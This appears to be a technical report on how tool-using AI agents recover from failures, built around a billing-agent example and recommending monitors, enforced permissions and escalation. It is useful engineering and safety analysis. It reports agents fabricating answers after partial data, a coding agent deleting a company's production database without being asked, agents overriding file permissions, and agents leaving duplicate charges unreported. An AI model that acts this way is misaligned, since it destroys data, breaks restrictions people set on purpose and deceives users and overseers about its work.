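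| Retries of the same visibly failing call | Runs | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 34.3% | 20.7% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 69.0% | 11.9% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 82.2% | 7.0% |

Fabrication was most common when the agent hardly retried. Kaynar and colleagues attribute this to "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts bad data the first time it sees it and builds an answer on it. An agent that retries has detected a problem, and it usually reports it in the end.

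The table doesn't show that retrying prevents fabrication, because it counts only retries of calls that visibly failed. Runs in which a call returned half of the rows had a high fabrication rate, and they all fall into the table's first row because the call appeared to succeed. When the system clearly refused access, agents fabricated in 11% to 15% of runs however often they retried. Forcing an agent to make a call three times would probably waste two calls without reducing fabrication.

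An experiment by Kaynar and colleagues supports the explanation more directly. They kept the task, the tool and the moment of the fault the same, and changed only what the tool returned. The fabrication rate was 35.2% after a misleading part of the data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after a refusal. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate was 25% after partial data and zero after a refusal, but for Llama-3.1-8B it was 37% after partial data and still 33% after a refusal. Weak models may fabricate even when the message makes clear that the data is unavailable.

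When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agent's written reasoning before each action, fabrication also rose, from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models noticed fewer faults, but Kraishan compared separately trained models and relied on what they said about a fault, while Kaynar and colleagues changed one setting and graded the final answer. Removing an agent's written reasoning to save money is therefore risky, but that isn't evidence that a model sold for its reasoning will notice more faults.

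### Checking the answer before it goes out

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor to catch fabrications. Once an error appears in a run, a second language model reviews every later step. It can send the agent advice up to five times per run, for example to stop repeating a call. The monitor also checks the agent's final answer when it is submitted.

1. Code picks out the main values in the answer. If there are none to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
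2. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. The monitor rejects an answer that differs.
3. For other answers, code searches the tool results for the values. The monitor rejects the answer if none of them appears.
4. If the answer passes, a language model checks only whether it addresses the question the user asked.

When an answer is rejected, the agent receives advice and can revise the answer once, which limits the damage from a mistaken rejection. An early version asked a language model whether an answer was fabricated. It rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones, so it was little better than guessing.

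| | No monitor | Full monitor | Without the model's check in step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 33.0% | 31.9% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| Fabricated after partial data | 38.3% | 32.1% | 40.7% |

The full monitor improved both main outcomes, but reviewing the steps took an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, compared with 11 steps by the agent itself, and the last check could add one more. The monitor also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, so some of the improvement may come from a better model's advice. A team could spend the same money on running the agent with that model instead. Kaynar and colleagues didn't test this alternative.

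The effect varied between agents. The two Llama agents gained about 20 points in correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated 6.9 points less often but also lost 5.7 points in correct answers, perhaps partly because the recalculation was sometimes based on a misreading of the task and led to a correct result being rejected. Fewer fabrications may be worth that loss for an agent that pays invoices, since a clerk can finish the job when the agent reports that it failed.

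Partial data remained the main weakness. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never acted, because it responds only to errors and none appeared. Its recalculation doesn't help either. If the agent received half of the rows, the code adds up the same half and confirms the wrong total.

The harness needs information from outside the result to catch this. For instance, before the billing agent totals October's invoices, the harness could query the database for the invoice count and compare it with the number of rows it received. The value search can also miss errors because it rejects an answer only if none of the main values appears in the tool results. An answer with a real customer number and an invented balance could pass, so a billing team should check the balance separately.

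### Repeating without progress

Kraishan's results suggest that stuck agents rarely repeat the same request. After a fault, agents often called one tool at least three times in a row, but they nearly always changed the arguments.

| Fault | Three or more calls in a row to one tool | Three or more identical calls in a row | Extra steps compared with a run without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 21.4% | 1.1% | 0.5 |
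| Missing tool | 12.5% | 1.1% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 17.6% | 1.8% | 1.9 |
| Plausible wrong value | 22.2% | 0.8% | 0.6 |

This limits the simplest loop detectors. Gemini CLI's rule, which stops an agent after five identical calls, would have triggered in fewer than 2% of these trials. If the billing agent searches for "Acme Ltd", then "Acme Limited", then "ACME", no two calls match, even though the agent may be no closer to finding the customer.

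Counting calls to the same tool would catch this search, but it would also flag a lot of useful work. For example, an agent that records ten invoices calls the same tool ten times. Kraishan didn't report how often agents repeated a tool in runs without faults, so some of the 22.2% may be ordinary work.

A better detector checks the results of calls. The harness can count unsuccessful calls to each tool, including empty search results, and reset the count when a call returns something new. The count shouldn't depend on the arguments, because a model can always try another spelling. After three failures in a row, the harness could tell the billing agent to list all customers or ask the user for the customer number. An agent that checks every minute whether a payment has settled needs a time limit instead of a count.

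Repetition is often less harmful than fabrication. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, agents that retried a hopeless call three or more times were seldom correct, but 82% of them admitted failure. Repetition mainly wastes time and tokens, unless the repeated call changes something. Kraishan's agents reached their limit of 15 tool calls in 23% of runs without a fault and 25% to 32% of runs with one, an increase of less than 9 percentage points.

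In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues conclude that complicated tasks trap agents in futile trial and error, based on a measure of wasted steps. But the measure assigns every failed task the maximum value, even if the agent stopped after one call. High values on complicated tasks may therefore reflect failure more than repetition.

A missing tool was the only fault in Kraishan's tests that clearly reduced recovery. Final states matched in 39.9% of those trials, compared with 63.3% for pairs of runs without faults. Retrying can't restore a missing tool. Woo and colleagues' rules don't help either, because they treat this error as unclear and give the model no hint. A prepared list of substitutes, or an instruction to report the missing tool, would help the agent more.

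### Doing more than anyone allowed

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes at length from a post about the events by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

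Crane wrote that the agent encountered a credential mismatch, a problem with a service's login details, during a routine task. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the disruption lasted 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data.

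Most news accounts depend on Crane's post, and IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* mentions commenters who thought user error couldn't be ruled out. But Railway has confirmed the main events. In the company's account, Abdelwahab writes that the agent requested the deletion and that Railway carried it out immediately, with no way to undo it.

Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment and hadn't checked. This reply doesn't establish the cause, though many reports called it a confession. A model answers such a question by writing new text that fits the conversation, so a user who has just lost a database is likely to get an apology with a plausible reason. Kraishan cites studies by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues in which models' explanations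 left out things that had influenced their answers.

The log is better evidence than the agent's explanation. Investigators can use it to check whether the agent read Railway's documentation or looked up the volume before deleting it, but not whether the model "guessed" in any meaningful sense. A team that investigates a similar incident should first reconstruct the sequence of calls, then check the claims in the agent's explanation.

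OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that a model on a long-running task had acted against its instructions.

### When persistence becomes harmful

The same persistence can be useful after one error and harmful after another. If the email service is down, that isn't anyone's decision, and the company still wants the receipt to go out. An agent that waits, tries again and then uses an approved second service is doing what its owner would want.

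A service may refuse an agent's request because someone decided to block it. For example, an email service may return 403 because an administrator revoked the agent's access after it sent messages to the wrong customers. Any workaround the agent tries then goes against that decision, and a more capable agent is more likely to find one that works. The refusal could also be unintentional, such as when a password expires, but the agent usually can't tell which from the error message. Only the person who controls the access can confirm the reason, so the agent should escalate the refusal to them.

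Tests of recovery can reward agents for overriding access restrictions. Kaynar and colleagues set permissions that blocked access to some files, and normally prevented agents from changing them. When they let agents change the permissions on 24 tasks, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%.

Kaynar and colleagues describe this as the stronger model repairing its environment. That is reasonable for a test in which the refusal was an artificial fault. At a company, the file might contain salaries, and the same actions would violate a restriction someone had set on purpose. The final answer would be correct in both cases, so a test that grades only the answer can't distinguish a repair from a violation. The experiment also shows that a more capable model can be more likely to fail this way, since the weaker model rarely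 managed to use its new freedom.

A reviewer can look for this failure by listing every refusal in the logs and reading the next few calls. Retrying the same request once is usually harmless. A person needs to review any change to access settings, switch to different credentials or deletion that wasn't in the task instructions, even if the task succeeded.

### Instructions and enforced permissions

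An instruction makes an unwanted action less likely, but an enforced permission can make it impossible. Suppose a billing team tells its agent never to delete an invoice, and the agent obeys in 99.9% of the runs where deleting one seems to solve a problem. If that situation comes up 10,000 times a year, the team still loses about ten invoices. If the agent's database account has no right to delete invoices, the database rejects any delete request the agent sends.

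Instructions also cover only what their writers thought of. In its reply to Crane, the PocketOS agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands in Git, a system for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Taken literally, that rule doesn't cover storage volumes. A model can often work out a rule's purpose and apply it more widely, but nobody can rely on this in every run. The service that holds the data can check whether an account may delete it without interpreting anything.

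Enforcement works only if the permissions are narrow enough. The agent used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that PocketOS had created to manage web addresses. Crane said he didn't know the token could also be used to delete volumes. Railway enforced the token's permissions, but they were far too broad. A developer therefore has to test what an agent's credentials allow instead of relying on their intended purpose.

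Narrow permissions can't prevent every mistake, because an agent needs some power to do its work. A billing agent allowed to charge cards can charge the wrong one. Limiting the size of a charge reduces the possible loss, and a delay can give people time to correct a mistake. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, and after the incident the company applied the same delay to deletions through its API. That delay would have helped PocketOS regardless of why the agent erred. It doesn't work for emails, which can't be recalled after they arrive.

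The drawback of tight permissions is that the agent will stop more often and ask for help with harmless tasks. Kaynar and colleagues' agents, for instance, answered only 6.6% of tasks correctly when the system refused them access and they couldn't change that. A sensible division would let the billing agent read invoices, record new ones and charge up to a set amount without asking. Refunds and larger charges would need the clerk's approval, and the agent's account would be unable to delete records or change anyone's access, including its own.

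## Combining rules with model recovery and testing the result

The billing agent can follow fixed rules for the failures its developers understand and let the model work on the rest. One such policy has six steps.

| Step | What the harness does | What the step can break |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retry lookups | Repeats a failed lookup up to twice, with pauses | It repeats a write that somebody mislabeled as a lookup |
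| 2. Settle writes | Resends a charge with its original idempotency key, or searches for an invoice before recording it again | An expired key or an early search causes a duplicate |
| 3. Classify the error | Sends refusals to the billing clerk, and gives the model the other errors with a sentence of advice | A wrong label leads the model to the wrong response |
| 4. Limit the model | Allows three corrective calls, and blocks refunds, deletions and changes of access | The limit stops a model that was about to succeed |
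| 5. Check the result | Reads back each record and compares it with the request and with known limits | A false alarm makes the agent "repair" a correct record |
| 6. Escalate | Stops and gives the clerk a record of what the agent tried | A long outage fills the clerk's queue |

Retries come first because they use few resources and require no diagnosis. Handling of writes comes next, before the model, because Li proved that reasoning alone cannot distinguish a lost charge from a delayed one, while an idempotency key makes it safe to resend the charge in either case.

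The harness classifies an error before the model sees it so that it can add a sentence of advice or withhold a refusal. Such advice helped most small models correct their calls, and a model that sees a refusal might find a way around it.

A low limit on the model's recovery attempts probably does little harm. Half of the recoveries in the recordings that Duan and colleagues studied took at most two steps. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested agents that operate computers through the screen, and most of them recovered less often as the maximum number of recovery steps rose. The three agents in *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) completed 25% of tasks whatever their budget. The agents that repaired their own calls broke the benchmark's policies more often when a tool's interface had changed, so the harness should enforce permissions on corrective calls as strictly as on other calls.

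The harness can also block pointless retries. *RegenHarness* (2026), a design for robots, records the failure, the earlier attempts and the remaining budget before it plans another attempt. It can then block a repeat of the same action unless the agent has new evidence.

The check comes after the model's correction because a corrected call can succeed and still save the wrong data. Silent failures skip the first four steps, so the harness has to run the check after every successful call.

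AWS warns that recovery mechanisms that work separately can fail when combined. Suppose the check finds that the agent charged $735 instead of $585, and the model tries to correct this by charging $585. If the harness reuses the first charge's key, the payment service may return the first result and ignore the correction. If the harness creates a new key, the customer pays both amounts. Once a charge has gone through, the harness should therefore send any correction to the clerk, who can approve a refund.

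### Evidence for trying rules first

*CAX-Agent* describes a similar sequence for engineering simulations: fixed edits to the script, then a rewrite by the model, then more context, then help from a person. But its experiment tested rules and model recovery only separately, on 50 simple tasks with three runs each.

| | No recovery | Rules only | Model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that produced an image of the result | 69.3% | 77.3% | 92.7% |
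| Average score from a human rater, out of 4 | 2.74 | 3.17 | 3.59 |
| Times the script could run | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The model did much better than the four rules, but it had three chances to fix a script, while the rules had one. In the simulated benchmark of *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, plain retry completed 85.3% of tasks with one recovery attempt and 96.7% with three. That 11.4-point gain is about three-quarters as large as *CAX-Agent*'s 15.4-point gap, although the two benchmarks are too different to compare directly.

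A bad script in *CAX-Agent* also wasted only computing time. The result is a good reason to let a model correct harmless errors, but it doesn't show how the combined sequence performs or what would happen with payments.

### Checkpoints and rollback

A task can stop halfway, for example because the harness crashes between the charge and the invoice. The agent can then start again, or resume from a saved checkpoint. It can also roll back, which means restoring its own state or files to an earlier version.

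Restarting a task is simple and wastes little work if the agent has only just begun. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a rule that restarts the task if the agent has made few calls and resumes it otherwise. For the billing agent, though, even an early restart is dangerous if one of those calls was a charge.

Resuming can repeat a charge too. If the harness crashes after the payment service has taken the money but before saving the next checkpoint, the resumed agent finds no record of the charge and sends it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, lists such repeated actions among the failures that follow a restart. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites Durable Functions, a system for programs that must survive crashes. Its designers proved that it recovers correctly, but the proof excludes calls to outside services because repeating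 a call can have a visible second effect. The billing harness can avoid the problem by saving the idempotency key before it sends the charge and reusing that key when it resumes.

Rollback restores only what the harness controls. Returning the accounts database to its state before the charge makes the company's records less accurate, because they then show the invoice as unpaid even though the customer has been charged.

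### Compensating actions, and why an email is different

For effects outside its control, an agent needs a compensating action, a new action that makes up for an earlier one, such as a refund for a charge. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) explains the saga, the usual way to organize such actions. The developer splits a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the finished steps in reverse order.

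Suppose the billing agent has charged a card and recorded the invoice, and the harness then finds that both belong to another customer. A saga would void the invoice and then refund the charge.

The refund doesn't undo every effect of the wrong charge. The customer may have been short of money for several days, and the payment company may keep its fee. Another program may have included the charge in a revenue report before it was refunded. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) makes the general point that compensation doesn't necessarily reverse every outside consequence.

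No compensating action can remove a delivered email, because it is on a server that the sender doesn't control. The customer may already have read it and paid the wrong amount. The agent can send a correction, but the customer then has to work out which of the two emails to believe.

The remedy is to delay the email. *Janus* (2026) describes agent systems that put irreversible actions in an outbox, a queue that the system releases only after the rest of the job has succeeded. The billing harness could queue each receipt this way and send it after confirming the payment and the invoice. Each queued email still needs its own identifier, because a timeout during sending leaves it unclear whether the email was sent.

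A designer can decide in advance which actions need this treatment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorization for the last group. A draft invoice would be in the first group, a charge in the second and an email in the third.

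A compensating action also needs the right inputs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on prompts to find the inputs for compensating calls. A model that picks the wrong payment number would refund the wrong customer and leave the original error uncorrected. The billing harness should save the payment number when the charge succeeds and use it for any refund, so that the model doesn't have to supply it.

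### What public reports say about recovery

In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for public evidence that eight recovery mechanisms work in real use. The study covers 50 systems: 26 coding harnesses, 12 open-source systems for long-lived agents, and 12 research systems. It found 128 reports of somebody using a mechanism in a real run. Of these, 19 describe full recovery, 54 partial recovery and 45 failure, and 10 are unclear.

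| Mechanism | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs that help someone repair the run | 25 | 7 |
| Retries, sandboxes and result checks | 39 | 3 |

Several mechanisms worked as designed but still caused problems for users. When one person ran Aider's undo command, it removed both the agent's bad edit and the person's own unsaved changes. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, the revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents. After a Gemini CLI user chose "allow always" for a stuck installation, the agent deleted the contents of their home folders.

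These numbers aren't failure rates. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is GitHub issues, which developers mostly open when something breaks. Suppose users resume 10,000 sessions and 9,000 of them work. If one in 1,000 successful users writes about it and one in 20 unsuccessful ones does, the public record contains 9 successes and 50 failures. About 85% of the recorded outcomes would be failures, when the true failure rate was 10%.

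The study records one outcome for each mechanism in each system, so a checkpoint feature that has worked thousands of times counts once. Language models did the first rounds of classification, and Hapuarachchi then checked every final label without a second human reviewer.

Comparing the mechanisms is more useful than looking at the totals, though people may report some kinds of failure more readily than others. None of the 25 reports about logs describes an outright failure, because a saved history let someone find and repair the problem. This supports the last step of the billing policy. The clerk's record should contain every call with its time and key, the error that came back, and which effects the harness has and hasn't confirmed.

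None of the 38 non-research systems offers compensation for an agent's external actions. Two can clean up after a failed step, but only by removing data they wrote themselves. Three research systems have benchmark results for compensation. A billing team will therefore probably have to write its own refund step and test it with little help from others' experience.

### A hundred failures under three policies

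A worked example shows how the choice of policy depends on the assumptions made. It has 100 failures: 50 transient failures, 20 calls with bad arguments, 15 refusals, 10 ambiguous writes and 5 silent failures. Each ends with the agent completing the task, safely handing it to the clerk, or causing harm, such as a double charge, a wrong record, a broken restriction or a false answer.

The rates below are assumptions.

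- **Rules alone.** Retries clear 90% of transient failures, and keys settle 90% of ambiguous writes. A check in code catches two of the five silent failures. The harness hands everything else to the clerk.
- **The model alone.** It has no automatic retries, keys or enforced permissions. It completes 80% of tasks after a transient failure, a bad argument or an ambiguous write. It gets around a refusal or invents a result in 20% of cases, and it notices one silent failure.
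- **The combination.** The rules act first. The model receives the five remaining transient failures, completing two, and all the bad arguments.

The rates assumed for the model are higher than those in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, where agents answered correctly after 55% to 60% of transient faults and fabricated an answer after 6% to 15%. Two of those four agents used older Llama models.

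Each cell gives the number completed, handed over and harmful.

| Kind of failure | Rules alone | Model alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 transient | 45 / 5 / 0 | 40 / 7 / 3 | 47 / 3 / 0 |
| 20 bad arguments | 0 / 20 / 0 | 16 / 3 / 1 | 16 / 3 / 1 |
| 15 refusals | 0 / 15 / 0 | 0 / 12 / 3 | 0 / 15 / 0 |
| 10 ambiguous writes | 9 / 1 / 0 | 8 / 0 / 2 | 9 / 1 / 0 |
| 5 silent | 0 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 1 / 4 | 0 / 2 / 3 |
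| **All 100** | **54 / 43 / 3** | **64 / 23 / 13** | **72 / 24 / 4** |

The combination completes the most tasks, but rules alone cause the least harm. To rank the policies, a team has to put a price on each outcome. If a handover costs $5 of the clerk's time and a harmful outcome costs $50, the totals are

rules alone: 43 × $5 + 3 × $50 = $365,

model alone: 23 × $5 + 13 × $50 = $765,

combination: 24 × $5 + 4 × $50 = $320.

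The combination comes out $45 ahead before counting its extra model turns. Those would cost at most about $12, if 25 errors each used three turns at 15 cents each.

One more wrong invoice in 100 failures would change which policy is cheapest. If the model's corrections save wrong data in two of the 20 cases with bad arguments instead of one, the combination completes 71 tasks and causes five harmful outcomes. It then costs $370, which makes rules alone the cheapest policy.

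The cost of a harmful outcome matters as much. With the original rates, using rules alone is cheapest whenever that cost exceeds $95. A team that handles large payments might therefore send every charge with a bad argument to the clerk and let the model correct only lookups and draft invoices.

### A test procedure

A team can replace most of these assumptions with its own measurements.

1. Build a test copy of each service, with a ledger of charges, records and emails that the agent can't see.
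2. Cause each of the six kinds of failure on purpose, at several points in the task, and confirm that each one actually occurred.
3. Run the same tasks without any faults, with the recovery code switched on.
4. Give every policy the same limits on attempts, time and money.
5. Grade each run from the ledger and from the facts in the agent's answer.
6. Repeat the runs, and report how many succeeded under each policy.

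The second step is easy to get wrong, because an injected fault may never affect the agent. Kraishan removed one tool in each of 384 trials, but the agent called the missing tool in only 71% of them. Kaynar and colleagues' tool for returning partial data sometimes acted on a reply that had nothing to remove, such as a single row, and made no difference in 84 of 307 runs. Counting such runs as recoveries makes every policy look better than it is. Leaving them out also biases the result, because the only runs left are those in which the agent chose the faulty tool, so the team should report results both with and without them.

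The fifth step matters because, as Li found, agents rarely report the duplicates they cause.

### Runs without faults

Recovery code can damage a run that was going well. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, using a small model that carried out household tasks in a text simulation. They paused each run and continued it twice from the same point, once normally and once after the harness made the agent look at its surroundings again.

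Among 106 tasks where the agent already had correct information, the extra look rescued two that would have failed and ruined six that would have succeeded. When the agent had outdated information, the extra look rescued 17 and ruined 10. Both differences could be due to chance, but a test that included only outdated information would have shown the net gain of seven tasks and missed the net loss of four when the information was correct.

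Xiao and colleagues then trained a small program to predict when another look would help. In 300 new runs, the program raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%. It rescued 11 runs that would have failed and harmed two that would have succeeded, and it never intervened in the 75 runs with correct information. The billing team could apply the same idea by allowing a recovery step only after an error or a failed check.

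Fault-free runs also show how much an agent's results vary on their own. In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, the final state matched a fault-free run in 59.6% of trials. The difference is less than four points, which chance could explain. Without the fault-free baseline, a reader could wrongly blame timeouts for all the mismatches in the other 40% of trials.

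The baseline has to come from the model being tested, because models differ in how consistent their fault-free runs are. These runs matched each other 84.4% of the time with one version of Claude Haiku 4.5, but 41.7% of the time with three of the other models.

### Grading against known answers

Many studies use a language model to judge what an agent did. Kaynar and colleagues had two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same 216 runs. Each judge first chose a label for the agent's behavior, such as "retry loop" or "fabrication". It then compared the agent's final answer with the known answer and graded it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure.

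| What the judges graded | Same verdict | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 67% | 0.58 |
| Final answer against the known one | 94% | 0.91 |

κ (kappa) measures agreement after allowing for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance. With three possible verdicts, the judges would agree about a third of the time by chance, so 94% agreement gives (0.94 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.91.

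When the judges assigned behavior labels, they disagreed on a third of the runs, so changing the judge could alter the results more than changing the recovery policy does. Kraishan had a similar problem. Agreement between a model and a person was only κ = 0.47 when they used three labels for how an agent reacted to a fault, but rose to 0.69 with a yes-or-no label.

A measure can be poor even when judges agree on it. *CAX-Agent* counted a run as complete if it produced at least one image. Any two judges would agree on whether there was an image, but the image could show a wrong result. When human raters scored the images, the difference between rules and no recovery was no longer statistically significant.

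For the billing agent, ordinary code can do most of the grading. The ledger shows whether the customer paid exactly once, and a query shows whether the invoice has the right amount. The team needs a judge only for what the agent wrote to the user.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Small tests can't separate similar policies. Suppose one policy truly succeeds in 85% of runs and another in 90%. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of seeing one when none exists (a 5% significance level). The number of runs for each policy is roughly

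n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.85)²

= 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025 ≈ 680.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs.

The 680 runs have to be independent. If a team runs 34 tasks 20 times each, repeats of the same task share whatever makes it easy or hard, so the runs provide less information than 680 different tasks would.

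The team can reduce the number of runs it needs by continuing each run from the same failure under both policies, as Xiao and colleagues did. If 7% of runs fail under the first policy but succeed under the second, and 2% do the reverse, the success rate still rises from 85% to 90%, but about 280 pairs are enough. This works only if the test system can restore the agent and every service to their exact state at the moment of failure.

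Rare harm is harder to measure. If a policy causes no double charges in *n* runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If only 10% of the 680 runs contain an ambiguous write, the team has 68 relevant runs, and seeing no double charges in them rules out only rates above 4.4%. The most dangerous failures therefore need a separate test with a fault in every run.

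A comparison also has to report success rates. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, restarted agents from 12 failed tasks and tried three responses: retry, verify and replace the agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the best response was the same in two separate rounds of the test 85.4% of the time, but the chosen response succeeded in only 1.4% of new attempts. The results matched because every response had usually failed, which produced the same tie in both rounds.

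Xu and colleagues prove that a record of winners alone can't distinguish two policies with success rates of 90% and 80% from two with 20% and 10%. A team whose policies succeed only 20% and 10% of the time needs a different policy, not the better of the two. They also find that 487 of their 864 runs failed because the model didn't follow the format the test required, so a very low success rate can result from a problem with the test.

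### Signs in the logs that a rule needs changing

Tests with injected faults cover only the failures the team thought of, and outside services keep changing. The team can use the deployed agent's logs to find where the recovery policy no longer suits the failures that occur.

| Sign in the logs | Likely cause | Change to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Retries of one tool almost never succeed | The failures aren't transient | Remove that error from the retry rule |
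| The last permitted retry often succeeds | Outages last longer than the pauses | Lengthen the pauses before adding attempts |
| More errors match no label | A service has reworded its messages | Update the patterns |
| The model keeps correcting the same error | A tool description is out of date | Correct the description, or add a rule |
| The model often uses all its attempts | The limit is too low, or the task is impossible | Read a sample of the runs before changing the limit |
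| One invoice has two charges | The key changed between attempts | Have the harness create and save the key |
| The clerk approves most results that the check rejected | The check is too strict | Widen its limits |
| A substitute model has been running for days | Nobody noticed the original failure | Alert the team, and tell users about the switch |
| Cases wait longer for the clerk | The rules escalate too much, or the clerk needs help | Let the agent handle the safest kind of case |

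Some of these signs also appear in healthy systems, so the team should record how often each occurred when the agent was working well. AWS also advises setting a target recovery time for each kind of failure. If the target for a failed lookup is one minute and the average is now four, the team knows something has changed even if every lookup eventually succeeds.

It can also be a warning sign if the result check hasn't rejected anything for a month. Either the tools have returned no wrong results or the check has stopped running. The team can find out which by sending a wrong exchange rate through the test system.
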